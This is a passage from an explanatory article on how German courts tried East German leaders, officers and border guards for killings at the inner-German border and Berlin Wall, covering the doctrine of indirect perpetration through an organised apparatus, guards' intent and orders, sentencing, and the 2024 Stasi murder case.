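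The BGH held that a leader could be a perpetrator even though the guards were themselves guilty. It compared the leader with people whom everyone accepts as indirect perpetrators. Someone who acts through a deceived or mentally ill person often has much less control over the outcome, since the deception may fail or the person may behave unpredictably. A leader with an obedient hierarchy can count on the outcome, so it would be odd to treat the leader as a mere instigator when someone with less control counts as a perpetrator.

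The court also relied on the weight of the leader's contribution, observing that responsibility often increases with distance from the scene of the crime. It cited Friedrich-Christian Schroeder's 1965 book on the perpetrator behind the perpetrator. The Jerusalem court that convicted Adolf Eichmann had made much the same point in 1961. This argument is about blame, whereas the comparison with deceived tools is about control. A leader may deserve more blame than the guard because he could have changed the whole system, even if he had no influence over what happened on a particular night.

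The judges intended the test to reach well beyond East Germany. They said it could apply to mafia-type organised crime, to someone who knowingly exploits a state apparatus that acts unlawfully, and to responsibility in business enterprises. The remark about businesses was unnecessary for the decision, and the court gave it a single sentence.

### What the test did to the switch

The BGH did not mention the off-switch in its reasoning, but its test undermines most of the Berlin court's argument. An officer who can switch off a device still has a decision to make, as does a guard with a rifle. The test is whether the leader can rely on how the subordinate will decide. The East Germans switched off mines to protect the men who ambushed Gartenschläger, but an officer who did so to let a fugitive through would have disobeyed the order to prevent every escape.

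The Berlin court's argument also applies to more people than the court intended. If the power to switch a device off shows who controls it, the Council had more of that power than any officer, since it could have ended the use of all the devices with one resolution, as it later began to do. The argument would have been stronger if officers had decided for themselves each night whether to turn the devices on, because the Council's vote would then not have led almost automatically to anyone's death.

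The test concerns crimes committed through another person, but a mine is not a person. The BGH dealt with this by treating soldiers as acting unlawfully when they installed the devices, just as when they fired at fugitives. In the four SM-70 cases, the human act was therefore the mounting of the device, however long before the death, together with the orders behind it.

This raised the question of what the soldiers who did the mounting had intended. The Berlin court had not gone into detail, which mattered because under East German law no one could be an instigator unless someone else committed the crime intentionally. The BGH answered by pointing to the superiors who had given the orders, whose intent it considered self-evident. Under West German law the question did not need an answer, because an indirect perpetrator can act through someone whether or not that person knows what he is doing.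 The court mentioned this as an advantage of its solution. A judge can convict the people who sent a work detail without establishing what every soldier on it understood.

### The sentences

The BGH convicted all three men of intentional homicide as indirect perpetrators. It did not accept that they had been entirely subordinate to Honecker, despite his power, because each held important offices of his own. It even counted Albrecht's position against him, because the Council had admitted him as a regional party secretary, which showed the party's influence in state bodies.

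The Berlin court's sentences of seven and a half years for Kessler and five and a half for Streletz stood, because instigators and perpetrators face the same range of penalties. The BGH thought them lenient but defensible given the men's personal circumstances.

Albrecht lost the most from the change, because his three and a half years were no longer enough. The BGH imposed the five-year minimum itself rather than ordering a new trial, noting that he was less to blame than the other two. Together with earlier sentences from a court in Meiningen, his total rose from four and a half years to five years and one month. (The operative part of the judgment in the HRRS online database gives the new total to "K" instead of "A", but the reasons leave no doubt that the court meant Albrecht.)

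The court also had to decide how many crimes the men had committed. The prosecution wanted each killing counted as a separate crime. The BGH was inclined to group the deaths by the last Council resolution that preceded them, but the trial findings did not show when each resolution had reached the soldiers as an order. Establishing this would have taken a long time, and two of the defendants were in their seventies. The judges therefore assumed a single crime for each man, which was more favourable to the defendants.

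### The Politburo

The Politburo, the party's leading committee, ranked above the Council. On 25 August 1997 the Berlin Regional Court convicted three of its former members of intentional homicide. Krenz received six and a half years, and Günter Schabowski and Günther Kleiber received three years each. According to Blätter's *Die DDR vor dem Landgericht* (1997), the trial lasted more than 18 months, and three other defendants had dropped out because of illness. The three-year terms were possible because German law allows sentences below the ordinary five-year minimum in less serious cases of intentional homicide.

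All four victims in this case died from gunfire between 1984 and 1989. The BGH (1999) upheld the convictions on 8 November and applied the 1994 test unchanged. But the evidence was harder to interpret than the Council's votes on splinter mines, because the Politburo resolutions of June 1985 and March 1986 did not mention shooting. They praised the troops for fulfilling their "class mission" and confirmed that this mission included keeping the border inviolable.

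The judges decided that everyone involved understood this phrase as an instruction to carry on as before, which meant shooting at fugitives if nothing else would stop them. They relied on evidence from inside the border troops. A former political officer testified that he had to explain to soldiers that shooting as a last resort was part of the class mission, and the orders that led to the killings referred expressly to the resolution of June 1985. This is good evidence of how subordinates read the phrase. To decide whether every member of the Politburo read it the same way, the courts relied on what the defendants knew. The Politburo received regular reports about violent incidents, and its members could follow the Western media.

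For each death, the trial court traced the orders from the Council resolution down to the instructions guards received before their shift. In one case, Krenz had voted for a resolution on 2 February 1984, and the minister's annual order based on it took effect at midnight on 1 December. Guards killed a man at the Berlin Wall a little over three hours later. The BGH still found the chain of orders unbroken. It reasoned that any military organisation passes orders down before they take effect, so the guards must have been instructed under the new order even though their shift had begun the evening before.

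Krenz might have been outvoted if he had opposed that resolution, but the BGH considered this irrelevant. Someone who has actively contributed to a death cannot escape liability by showing that another person would probably have caused it without him.

Schabowski and Kleiber argued that they had had little influence, since members tended to keep to their own fields and neither had sat on the Council at the time of the resolutions. The BGH replied that they had full voting rights "and thus also control over the act". This is hard to accept literally, because no single vote could keep the border regime in place or end it. The court then gave a better reason, that a person who votes for the decisions of the most powerful body in the state cannot be a mere helper of those who carry them out. Members could also speak on any subject and did not lose their seats for critical remarks.

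The defendants' other main argument was that Moscow had the final say. The BGH accepted that East Germany could not have opened the border against the Soviet Union's will, but held that the Politburo could decide how to guard it and had done so. East Germany removed the mines and SM-70s without getting Soviet agreement first, which caused a crisis between the two governments. The leadership also posted extra guards during state visits, which further proved that it could secure the border without shooting. The removal of the SM-70s therefore became evidence against the politicians even in a case where the devices had killed nobody, because it showed that they could have made the border less deadly.

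Krenz left prison in December 2003 after serving nearly four years, according to CBS News' *Probation In Berlin Wall Deaths*.

### Guilty of doing nothing

The remaining Politburo case went further, because the court found no resolution that the defendants had voted for. Herbert Häber belonged to the Politburo from May 1984 to November 1985, and Siegfried Lorenz and Hans-Joachim Böhme from April 1986 to November 1989. Prosecutors charged them with intentional homicide by omission, alleging that they had failed to work to change the border regime.

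The Berlin Regional Court acquitted all three on 7 July 2000. It accepted that they had a duty to press for a more humane border and that this was not too much to ask of them. But it thought East German law required clear proof that their inaction had caused the deaths, and it found none. NNBW's *Three former East German Politburo members cleared* described this as the first acquittal of former senior officials on trial over the border policy.

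The BGH (2002) overturned the acquittals on 6 November 2002. The judges found two sources for the legal duty to act that such a charge requires. First, East Germany's constitution guaranteed citizens the protection of state and social bodies, and the Politburo was the most important of these. Second, Politburo members were responsible for the border regime, which constantly threatened the lives of peaceful fugitives, so they had a duty to supervise it as a source of danger.

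The BGH required the leaders to propose changes in the Politburo that would have stopped the killing, at least by posting more guards who could catch fugitives by hand. They had to do this even if they risked losing their offices. They were not required to open the border.

Causation was the difficult part. An omission does not physically cause anything, so German courts ask whether the required act would have prevented the harm. If Lorenz had proposed a change, the Politburo's majority would probably have voted him down, and the same was true of every other member. If courts had applied this test to each member separately, nobody would have been responsible, even though the Politburo as a whole could have stopped the shooting at once.

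The BGH therefore asked what would have happened if all the members had done their duty. It had developed this approach in 1990, in a case about managers who had failed to recall a leather spray that made customers ill. If each could excuse himself by pointing to the others, the duty would bind none of them. Members had to try even if they were likely to fail, and were excused only if failure was certain.

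Some scholars disagreed. Erich Samson thought that only the members who had first made it clear that they would not budge should be liable, not those who had then given up. The BGH replied that they all had the same duty. Friedrich Dencker compared the requirement to Gessler's hat, which the Swiss had to salute in the legend of William Tell, suggesting that the law was demanding an empty gesture. The court answered that the law has to assume that people will obey it, and so cannot acquit one member because the others were expected to disobey. This is persuasive for a committee of equals, but much less so for someone whose superiors are determined to ignore him. The BGH excluded most such people by limiting the duty to the top leadership, and considered the possibility of finding a similar duty in officials below the Politburo entirely remote.

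Other scholars, including Roxin, objected that nobody can commit a crime through another person by doing nothing, because doing nothing gives that person no impulse. The BGH held that no impulse was needed. The law attributed the guards' acts to the Politburo's members because they headed the hierarchy, and this attribution took the place of an act of their own.

The BGH sent the case back to Berlin instead of convicting the men itself, because they had been acquitted at trial and so had had no opportunity to challenge the findings of fact. It also gave the new court guidance on Häber, who had used his contacts in West Germany to seek small improvements for people on both sides of the border. The BGH said he may have fulfilled his duty in this way, and that open opposition in the Politburo might have ruined the little he could achieve. But if he had voted for the resolution of June 1985,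 these efforts could only reduce his punishment, which would then have to be as light as the law allowed.

The Berlin court convicted Häber on 11 May 2004 but imposed no punishment. According to Expatica's *Ex-Politburo members go free over Berlin Wall deaths* (2004), the judge explained that he had tried to change the system from inside. He told the court that he had lost his seat for supporting reform and that the leadership had then sent him to a psychiatric clinic.

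Lorenz and Böhme were convicted on 6 August 2004, and neither went to prison. Reports of their sentences differ. DW's *Ex-East German Officials Convicted for Wall Shootings* (2004) and Expatica give 15 months, suspended. Graupner, writing a day later, gives one year, and CBS News describes "a year of probation". The court applied East German law, which the BGH had pointed out allowed a "conviction on probation", in which the judge set a probation period and a separate prison term for anyone who failed it. The court may therefore have set one year of probation, with 15 months in prison for failing it. That would fit every report except Graupner's, which could have mistaken the probation period for the prison term. Without the text of the judgment this is a guess, but 15 months is the better-supported figure for the prison term.

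### Roxin's objections and the doctrine abroad

The BGH accepted Roxin's main argument but did not adopt his theory as he had framed it. He recognised three ways of controlling a crime that someone else commits: forcing the person to act, deceiving him, or commanding an apparatus whose members are interchangeable. Interchangeability is central to his version. The leader need not care who carries out the order, because if one person refuses, another will step in. The BGH described this idea but left it out of its own test, which refers to regular procedures and the subordinate's unconditional readiness to act.

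One reason to be wary of interchangeability is that the guards who shot the man on the ladder in December 1984 had about five seconds, too little time for anyone to replace them. For this kind of reason, Schroeder had emphasized the subordinate's readiness to commit the crime. Defenders of Roxin can reply that the leader controls the system over months and years, not each shot, and that one successful escape does not change this. The dispute matters less for the SM-70. If a soldier refused to mount the device, his commander had time to send another, and once mounted, it worked without anyone being ready to shoot.

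Roxin also objected to the extension to businesses. In his view, the apparatus must operate outside the law, as the Nazi killing machinery did. An employee of an ordinary company who receives a criminal instruction can refuse with the law on his side, so the manager cannot rely on obedience in the same way. This is a serious objection to the 1994 wording, because almost every company is a hierarchy with regular procedures. Unless courts read "almost automatically" strictly, the exception would replace the rule. The BGH repeated the reference to businesses in 1999. In 2002 it referred only to various kinds of "hierarchies of command", but it did not say it was narrowing the test.

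An Argentine court used the theory in 1985, before the BGH did, to convict leaders of the military junta. The country's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning the following year and treated the leaders as accessories. In April 2009 a chamber of Peru's Supreme Court convicted the former president Alberto Fujimori as an indirect perpetrator of two massacres, in which an army death squad killed 25 people in 1991 and 1992, and sentenced him to 25 years. The judges drew on Roxin's work and the German border cases. Prosecutors had no written order to kill, so the judges inferred Fujimori's control largely from how the intelligence services operated under him.

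The International Criminal Court in The Hague had clearer law to apply than the German judges did. Its founding treaty lets it punish anyone who commits a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", a question the German legislature had left open. In 2008 its pre-trial judges relied on the doctrine of control through an organisation when they sent Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, to trial over an attack on the village of Bogoro.

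In 2014 the trial judges found that prosecutors had proved neither that the militia was the kind of apparatus the doctrine required nor that Katanga had controlled it in the required way. A majority instead convicted him of contributing to a group's crimes, and he was sentenced to 12 years in prison. The East German leaders had commanded a disciplined state army that kept minutes, and courts can seldom expect such proof from a loose alliance of local fighters. Judges in The Hague still used the doctrine in 2019 to convict another Congolese commander, Bosco Ntaganda, of some of his crimes.

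In 2012 Christine Van den Wyngaert, a Belgian judge on the court, argued that committing a crime "through another person" requires influence over that person, and criticised the German theory for substituting control over an abstract organisation. Her objection applies with some force to the Council members, who had never met the soldiers at the fence. The BGH would answer that they did not need personal influence over the soldiers because they had an army to act through.

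## How were the guards who fired, and their commanders, judged?

In two Berlin Wall cases, both involving 20-year-old fugitives, the BGH settled that the guards were guilty. It later convicted the Council members as perpetrators acting through guilty guards.

### Michael Schmidt

The death of Michael Schmidt led to the judgment of November 1992. At 3.15 a.m. on 1 December 1984 he leaned a ladder against the Wall and climbed towards West Berlin. Two guards in a watchtower saw him. The one in command, a 20-year-old corporal, called on him to stop, fired warning shots and then shot at him from 150 metres. His 23-year-old subordinate, who had left the tower on the corporal's instructions, leaned against the Wall and fired from about 110 metres. Together they fired 52 rounds.

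A bullet from the corporal's rifle hit Schmidt in the back when he already had one hand on top of the Wall. A bullet from the other rifle hit his knee and did not contribute to his death. He reached a hospital shortly before 5.30 and died at 6.20. Prompt treatment would have saved him, but secrecy rules that the guards knew nothing about delayed it.

On 5 February 1992 the Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of jointly committing intentional homicide, so the guard who had hit only the knee was also guilty of the killing. The corporal received a juvenile sentence of 18 months and the older guard 21 months in prison. The court suspended both sentences, which became final when the BGH dismissed the appeals.

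### Chris Gueffroy

On 5 February 1989 Chris Gueffroy and a friend went to the Wall believing that guards would not shoot to kill during a foreign state visit. They also expected that if guards arrested them, East Germany would soon deport them to the West. They carried two home-made grappling hooks. At about 11.30 p.m. they climbed the inner wall, set off an alarm at the signal fence and ran for the last fence.

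Four conscripts, in two pairs, were on duty nearby. The leader of one pair fired six single shots at the fugitives' feet from more than 100 metres. His partner fired 12 rounds in three or four bursts. The other pair ran to within 39 metres. By then Gueffroy was standing with his back to the fence, giving his friend a leg up. The second pair's leader, who had no rifle, shouted at his partner to shoot. The partner knelt, braced his arm on his knee and fired three single shots. He aimed the first two at Gueffroy's feet and hit one of them. When Gueffroy did not fall, he aimed the third at his upper body and hit him in the heart.

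The friend survived a bullet through the foot and received a three-year sentence for trying to cross the border. The guards received medals and a cash bonus. On the Stasi's instructions, the death certificate recorded a ruptured heart muscle instead of a shot through the heart.

In January 1992 the Regional Court sentenced the man who had fired the fatal shot to three and a half years for homicide. It gave the guard who had fired in bursts a suspended two-year sentence for attempted homicide, and acquitted the two leaders. The BGH (1993) upheld the homicide conviction on 25 March 1993 but set aside the sentence, and suggested one short enough to suspend. It acquitted the guard who had fired in bursts, and ordered a new trial for the leader who had shouted. In 1994 the Regional Court gave the man who had fired the fatal shot a suspended two-year sentence.

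### When automatic fire proves intent

The guards who killed Schmidt did not want him dead, nor did they think he was a spy or a criminal. They aimed at his legs. But they knew that a Kalashnikov on automatic drifts off target after the first round, so firing bursts made both a hit and a fatal hit more likely. Their instructions required aimed single shots at the legs first, and they skipped that step because they meant to stop him even if it killed him. They knew that he might die and accepted it, which met both elements of conditional intent.

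In the Gueffroy case, the BGH rejected the view that automatic fire at a fugitive always proves conditional intent. The trial judges had reasoned that the guard who fired in bursts knew how widely his rifle scattered, and must therefore have accepted that he might kill. The BGH replied that the danger of an act is normally evidence only of what a person knew. It can also indicate that he accepted a death, but only if the danger was so extreme that death was especially likely and he carried on regardless.

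This guard was a very good shot. He had set his rifle to automatic by mistake, and the court could not rule out that he had aimed three or four metres to one side of the fugitives. The judges inferred that he had done so to avoid killing them. Afterwards he told a colleague he feared the fatal bullet was his. The trial court treated this as a sign of intent, but the BGH thought it at least as likely that he had meant to miss and blamed himself for carelessness.

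The evidence against the man who fired single shots was much stronger. The light was good, the distance was short, and the rifle was very accurate in that mode. He had hit a foot when he aimed at the feet, so the judges inferred that he had also aimed at the chest when he hit it. Because the judgment depended mainly on where each man had aimed, he was found guilty of homicide, while the guard who used automatic fire went free.

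The BGH later wrote that it had never based a border guard's conviction on shots fired without intent to kill. This protected guards who had tried to miss. It also meant that the outcome often depended on a guard's own account of where he had aimed, years after the event, with the state's records destroyed. (After Gueffroy's death, the Stasi had all the regiment's papers on the shooting destroyed.)

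### Obedience to orders

West and East German military law had nearly the same rule on orders. A soldier who committed a crime on orders was guilty only if he realised it was a crime, or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew. The West German rule was written for West German soldiers, so the BGH applied it to the guards by analogy, in their favour.

In the Gueffroy case the judges first had to decide whether there was an order to kill. By 1989 superiors no longer told these guards to "destroy" fugitives. Officially they were to shoot only to disable, and not at people fleeing alone. But their superiors also told them they would be praised for stopping a lone fugitive, since they could always say he had seemed to reach for a weapon. The trial court called this a perfidious double strategy and concluded that there was no specific order to kill.

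The BGH disagreed. It found that the superiors had deliberately left the official instructions vague and had filled the gaps by giving hints and rewards and by not investigating killings. The guards feared military prison if they missed too obviously. They understood all of this together as binding, as their superiors intended, so it was legally an order.

This finding did not excuse the guard who fired the fatal shot, because the judges held that the order was obviously criminal. Under their standard, the crime must be plain to an average soldier with the same information, without reflection or inquiry. A soldier has no duty to examine his orders, and he may obey if he has doubts he cannot resolve. The judges considered the crime plain here because the guard had aimed at the chest of an unarmed man who threatened nobody. They also noted that before his military service he had regarded such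 shootings as a crime against humanity, that he knew of the ban on shooting during state visits, and that guards generally hoped to finish their service with "white gloves", meaning without having shot at anyone.

This reasoning is open to challenge, because the court also accepted that he believed his act was lawful when he fired. The two findings are compatible, since the test is what an average soldier would see, not what this one thought. But the average soldier at the border had been through the same training. The talk of white gloves is the best evidence that guards sensed something was wrong, although people also hope to avoid unpleasant duties they consider lawful.

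The order did help him at sentencing. The trial court had counted his "coldness" against him, but the BGH said there was no basis for this if he had been trying to obey the order.

### Indoctrination, youth and not knowing

A guard could also argue that he had not known his act was wrong, whether or not he had been ordered to do it. German law excuses such a mistake only if the person could not have avoided it. The BGH held that the mistake is normally avoidable where a crime is obvious. But it found that the pair leader who had fired only at the fugitives' feet could not have avoided believing that such shots were lawful, so he was not even guilty of causing bodily harm.

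The defence also succeeded where guards had killed armed deserters. According to Hertle's *Die strafrechtliche Aufarbeitung der Todesschüsse an der Berliner Mauer*, the BGH excused these killings because desertion was a serious crime under East German military law and the guards could not have been expected to see that shooting was unlawful.

Political instruction had taught the guards that honest citizens could apply to leave, so those who fled were criminals and traitors. The judges treated this as a reason for leniency, but not as an excuse. The instruction did not always work. Before his posting, one of the four guards in the Gueffroy case refused to say that he would shoot at people. His superiors put him on kitchen duty, where other soldiers mocked him until he gave in.

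The Federal Constitutional Court was more cautious in 1996. It said the gravity of a human rights violation does not by itself show that an indoctrinated soldier could recognise it as a crime, so courts had to explain why the particular soldier could. It found the criminal courts had not discussed this in detail, but accepted their conclusion that sustained fire at an unarmed fugitive was so dreadful that anyone could see it was wrong.

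Youth affected the punishment in these cases. The corporal at Schmidt's ladder received a juvenile sentence because of his age, but his age did not excuse him. The central question in Strasbourg became whether a 20-year-old could have known that he was committing a crime.

### K.-H.W. v. Germany

On the night of 14 February 1972, two guards saw Manfred Weylandt, aged 29, swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted, fired warning shots and then fired at him, and a bullet hit him in the head. Officials told his widow that he had killed himself and that they had already buried his ashes. In 1993 the Berlin Regional Court gave one of the guards, whom the published judgment calls K.-H.W., a suspended juvenile sentence of one year and ten months. The court noted that he could have fired into the water without risk, because nobody could have traced the bullets.

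The European Court of Human Rights decided *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001) by 14 votes to 3, on the same day that it ruled unanimously against the East German leaders. The majority acknowledged that its reasoning about the leaders did not automatically apply to a young soldier who had to obey them. But it held that he could have foreseen that he was committing a crime, because the constitution and the criminal code were available to everyone, and that even a private could not blindly obey orders that so flagrantly violated the right to life. He had also volunteered for three years' service, knowing that he might be sent to the border.

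Judge Cabral Barreto, who dissented, asked what the man could have learned about the law in 1972. There were no court decisions to consult, and it was easy to guess what an East German lawyer would have told him. He could, however, foresee a disciplinary inquiry if he did not shoot. Cabral Barreto also thought that the time limit for prosecution had expired in 1987. The majority had answered this point by citing an East German provision that exempted human rights crimes from time limits.

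Judge Pellonpää, joined by Judge Zupančič, distinguished K.-H.W. more sharply from the leaders, who could not rely on a system they had created. Pellonpää considered K.-H.W. partly a victim of that system. The soldier's orders came from bodies that the constitution had made responsible for defence, and Pellonpää thought it unreasonable to expect a private to resolve a conflict between those orders and the statutes. K.-H.W. had enlisted reluctantly because his father, a career officer, insisted.

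Two judges in the majority shared some of these doubts. Judge Bratza, joined by Judge Vajić, accepted that the guard could hardly have foreseen being prosecuted. But Bratza treated whether the guard could have foreseen that the act was an offence as a separate question, and on that he deferred to the German courts.

Bratza's distinction is the best defence of the result, because without it any state could protect its agents by never prosecuting them. The majority's point about volunteering is much weaker, because a recruit may know that he could be ordered to shoot without knowing that obeying would be a crime. The dissenters were probably right about what an ordinary recruit would have believed, so the conviction depends on holding the guard to what he should have recognised.

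### The officers

The BGH (1996) considered the position of officers, who both received and gave orders, in a case about the commander of a border regiment. On 7 February 1966 a building worker trying to reach West Berlin became trapped in barbed wire, lying on his stomach. The commander heard shots, drove to the scene and saw the man, who had no chance of getting free, make a movement towards the West. The commander emptied his pistol at him and missed, then called for a Kalashnikov and fired several aimed shots from 15 to 20 metres. Other soldiers fired too, and four bullets hit the man.

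The Regional Court thought it highly likely that the commander had fired the fatal shots but could not prove it, so it convicted him only of attempted homicide and sentenced him to three years. On 4 March 1996 the BGH changed the verdict to completed homicide, reasoning that he was guilty whoever had fired the fatal shots. If the bullets were his, he had killed the man himself. If they came from a soldier who also accepted the man's death, the two were joint perpetrators despite their difference in rank.

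The remaining possibility was that a soldier had meant only to fire in front of the man to block his way, and had hit him by accident. The judges held that in that case the commander was an indirect perpetrator. By shooting in his subordinates' presence, he had implicitly ordered them to shoot, and they had understood and obeyed. Because he was a regimental commander, this order gave him control over the act. It made no difference whether the soldier was guilty of anything, or whether the commander had exceeded his own orders. He had wanted the man shot, and a death from a badly aimed bullet differed only slightly from what he had imagined.

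The decision therefore treated a superior as the perpetrator of a killing by someone who may not have intended to kill anyone. The judges did not decide, however, whether every order by a military superior establishes the same control. They thought it likely that, under the 1994 test, a regimental commander could be liable simply for passing the border regime down the chain of command, but the trial court had not made the necessary findings. They considered imposing the five-year minimum themselves, then sent the case back for a new sentence.

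Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, the general who headed the border troops, was much closer to the source of the orders. In 1996 the Berlin Regional Court sentenced him to six and a half years, the same term that Krenz later received. This was a year more than Streletz received, although Streletz had sat on the Council that approved the policy and Baumgarten had carried it out.

### How many people the courts convicted

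Berlin prosecutors brought 112 indictments against 246 people over the violence at the Wall. The courts convicted 132 of them: 10 members of the party leadership, 42 senior military men and 80 guards. Hertle gives these ranges for their sentences:

| Position | Sentence in months |
|---|---|
| Guards | 6–24, usually suspended |
| Regimental commanders | 20–30 |
| Heads of border brigades or regional commands, and their deputies | 6–39 |
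| Head of the border troops, his deputies and army leaders | 12–78 |
| Party leadership | 36–78 |
| National Defence Council | 60–90 |

Baumgarten's sentence is the highest in its range. The table leaves out the lighter outcomes for Häber, Lorenz and Böhme in 2004.

Prosecutors in Neuruppin, Brandenburg, handled deaths on the outer ring around West Berlin separately. They charged 39 guards and 12 officers. All the officers and 19 of the guards received suspended sentences, and one guard received ten years for murdering Walter Kittel. The courts acquitted 17 guards, and the other two were unfit for trial.

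The national figures are higher. Marxen, Werle and Schäfter (2007), in *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht*, counted 466 people charged with violence at the border, including repeat charges against the same person. Courts reached a verdict on 385 of them, convicting 275 and acquitting 110. Berlin and Neuruppin together account for 164 of the convictions. Most of the others presumably came from the states along the rural border, where the mines were. Newspapers printed lower totals in 2004, perhaps partly because the last border case did not end until 2005.

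The national count also casts doubt on Hertle's statement that nearly half of the Berlin defendants were acquitted. If there were only 110 acquittals nationwide, including 17 in the Neuruppin cases, Berlin had at most 93, or 38% of the people charged there. Hertle's figure probably includes people whose cases ended without a verdict, as Honecker's did. Defendants were usually acquitted because nobody could identify the person who had fired the fatal shot or prove that he had intended to kill.

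### Why most of the sentences were suspended

Of the 266 people who received prison sentences for border violence, 236 had them suspended. German law allows suspension only for terms of up to two years, and courts reached such terms by treating the killings as less serious cases. They suspended every prison sentence of two years or less, whereas in ordinary homicide cases in 1996 courts refused suspension for about 16% of sentences that short.

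The judges gave several reasons for leniency. The guards were young, had grown up under constant political instruction and served in a hierarchy that suppressed doubt. Many years had passed since the killings, and older defendants would have found prison especially hard. In the Gueffroy case the BGH added that the guard had been at the very bottom of the military hierarchy and was "in a certain way" a victim of the border regime.

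Marxen and colleagues regard the mild sentences as evidence that the courts weighed individual guilt carefully, and as an answer to the charge of victors' justice. Hertle reports that many people thought there were too many acquittals and the sentences were too low, and he concludes that much of the suffering went unpunished. Both assessments can be correct. A guard given a suspended sentence was still convicted of homicide, but that may mean little to a family that saw him leave the courtroom free.

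### The murder conviction of 2024

In 2007 Marxen and colleagues thought further charges were very unlikely, because the time limit for every offence except murder had expired on 3 October 2000. But one more case did reach court. The Irish Times' *Ex-Stasi officer sentenced over Berlin Wall killing in 1974* (2024) describes how Czesław Kukuczka, a 38-year-old Pole, went to his country's embassy in East Berlin on 29 March 1974. He had a briefcase containing a manhole cover with wires hanging from it, said it was a bomb and demanded to go to West Germany. The ambassador called the secret police.

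Stasi officers took him to the border crossing at Friedrichstrasse station, where one of them shot him in the back. An ambulance took him to the Stasi's distant prison hospital instead of the nearest hospital, and he died there. The Stasi shredded its files on the killing, but in 2016 archivists reconstructed a document listing officers who had received awards soon after the shooting. The Independent (2024) called this document key to the case.

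On 14 October 2024 the Berlin Regional Court convicted Manfred Naumann, a former Stasi lieutenant, of murder and sentenced him to ten years. The prosecution had asked for twelve. According to Polskie Radio, the court found that he had acted on his superiors' orders, but this did not prevent his conviction, just as it had not prevented the guards' convictions.

Prosecutors had to prove murder because the time limit for ordinary intentional homicide had passed. The aggravating feature was treachery. Aufarbeitungsbeauftragte Brandenburg's *Aufarbeitungsbeauftragte zum Urteil im Stasimord Prozess* (2024) cites testimony that the shot, from close range, took Kukuczka completely by surprise. The court presumably applied the East German code as the milder law, since its minimum sentence for murder was ten years, whereas West German law prescribes life imprisonment.

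Naumann appealed. The BGH reviewed the case on 7 December 2026, and *Stasi-Mord am Tränenpalast* (Rath, 2026) reported the same day that his conviction was final. Naumann was 83, and the killing had happened more than 52 years earlier. Prosecutors in any other border killing will also have to prove murder.

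## What happened to the people who built, laid and maintained the devices?

On 9 November 2004, a Berlin court convicted four former East German officers for their technical work on the SM-70 but imposed no punishment. Of all the border trials, this one came closest to holding a weapon's designers responsible for the deaths it caused, but newspaper reports were brief and disagreed about what the men had done and the name of the crime. The law behind the verdict is easier to follow in a BGH judgment of 26 April 2001, which concerned three officers who had maintained the fence mines or laid earth mines.

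### Orders to maintain the mines

The Schwerin Regional Court had acquitted the three officers in August 2000, and prosecutors appealed against most of the acquittals. The BGH identified the men only by initials. N. was chief of staff of a border regiment at Salzwedel until mid-1979 and then commanded another at Schönberg. Sch. became his chief of staff there in 1980 and took over the regiment on 1 September 1983.

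N. and Sch. contributed to the deaths and injuries at the fence only by helping to prepare written orders. The minister's annual order went to the head of the border troops, then to three regional commands, then to the regiments, and each level made it more specific. In a regiment, the chief of staff collected contributions from the other officers and wrote a draft, which the commander issued as his own order. The orders that N. and Sch. worked on included rules for operating, servicing and repairing the mine barriers.

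SM-70s hit three fugitives while these orders were in force. In July 1979 a man reached the West badly injured. In January 1982 another climbed the fence, set off several mines and also reached the West, where surgeons saved his life with two operations. On 4 September 1983 a man who had got past the signal fence tried to dig under the last fence with a camping spade. He set off two mines and died within minutes.

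The Regional Court treated N. as an accessory to attempted homicide in 1979, when he only drafted the order, and as a perpetrator in the other two cases, when he issued it. It treated Sch. as an accessory in those two cases because he had written the drafts. N. had handed over his regiment four days before the man with the spade died, but his order still applied, and the BGH found no fault with the Regional Court's classification.

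The judges added that this case differed from one they had decided seven weeks earlier because these officers had also contributed to the operation and upkeep of the mines. Helping to write the annual orders was apparently not enough in itself. Treating upkeep as part of the killing makes practical sense. Weather, deer and birds set off the SM-70 so often that the troops strung an extra wire for birds to perch on, and each exploded mine had to be replaced. The barrier that killed a man in 1983 therefore depended on recent maintenance as much as on the original installation.

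The Regional Court had nevertheless acquitted both men because it thought they had made an unavoidable mistake about the law. It cited their immersion in the party's ideology and noted that killing was not the direct purpose of the mines. It also believed they could not have resolved any doubts by thinking about them.

The BGH rejected all of this. Indoctrination was the normal background to crimes of this kind, so it could not count as a special circumstance. Whether killing was the direct aim mattered to intent, and the Regional Court had already found that the men accepted the possibility of deaths. As for thinking it through, the men were educated officers who knew that the barriers had no military importance and served mainly to stop people from leaving. The judges contrasted them with the conscripts who had fired at fugitives' feet without meaning to kill, and whose mistake the BGH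 had excused in 1993.

### The captain who laid the mines

M., the third officer, was a captain who commanded a mine-clearing company. On 30 August 1979 his soldiers laid 2,340 PPM-2 earth mines in three fields near Schönberg. He organised the work, instructed and checked the teams, and made sure that none of his men used the opportunity to escape. Nobody altered the fields until the troops cleared them in June 1984.

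The two men who each lost a foot in these minefields in the autumn of 1981 had both come from the West. One, who was drunk, stepped on a mine a few paces past a border barrier. The other, who had a psychosis, climbed a fence nine days later. West German customs officers called to him to stop and East German soldiers told him to go back, but he ignored them all. They could see him, but once he was in the minefield they could not prevent the explosion.

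Until then, all the mine cases that had reached the BGH concerned people leaving East Germany. The judges treated unarmed people entering the country the same way, as long as they endangered nobody, even where the person who laid the mines intended only to injure.

The BGH agreed that M. had himself committed grievous bodily harm against both men, which put him in a worse legal position than an accessory. The men were injured more than two years after he had finished work, but no one else had to do anything between the laying of the mines and the injuries. An engineer who designs a mine or writes a maintenance schedule is easier to see as a helper, because somebody else has to put the device in place.

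M. was not punished for the attempted killings because German law exempts a person who voluntarily prevents an attempted crime from being completed. East German recovery teams had carried both men out of the minefield and taken them to hospital, and the Regional Court credited M. with the rescue although he had not carried it out. The BGH accepted this.

This rule produces odd results when the weapon is a mine. The fugitive of January 1982 reached the West with life-threatening injuries, and West German surgeons saved him, so the charge of attempted homicide remained. If East German soldiers had pulled him off the fence and a hospital had saved him, the same reasoning could have reduced the charge to bodily harm. The usual argument for sparing people who turn back is that it gives them a reason to save the victim, which makes little sense for an officer who laid the mine years earlier and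 may not have known that anyone had triggered it.

M. argued that he had seen no reason to question the legality of fenced and signposted minefields. This argument has some force, because armies on both sides of the Cold War treated marked minefields as ordinary military engineering, but it applies only to mines meant to stop an enemy army. The BGH thought it was as obvious to M. as to the other two that he was helping to maim people for crossing without permission, and it did not accept that his mistake was unavoidable.

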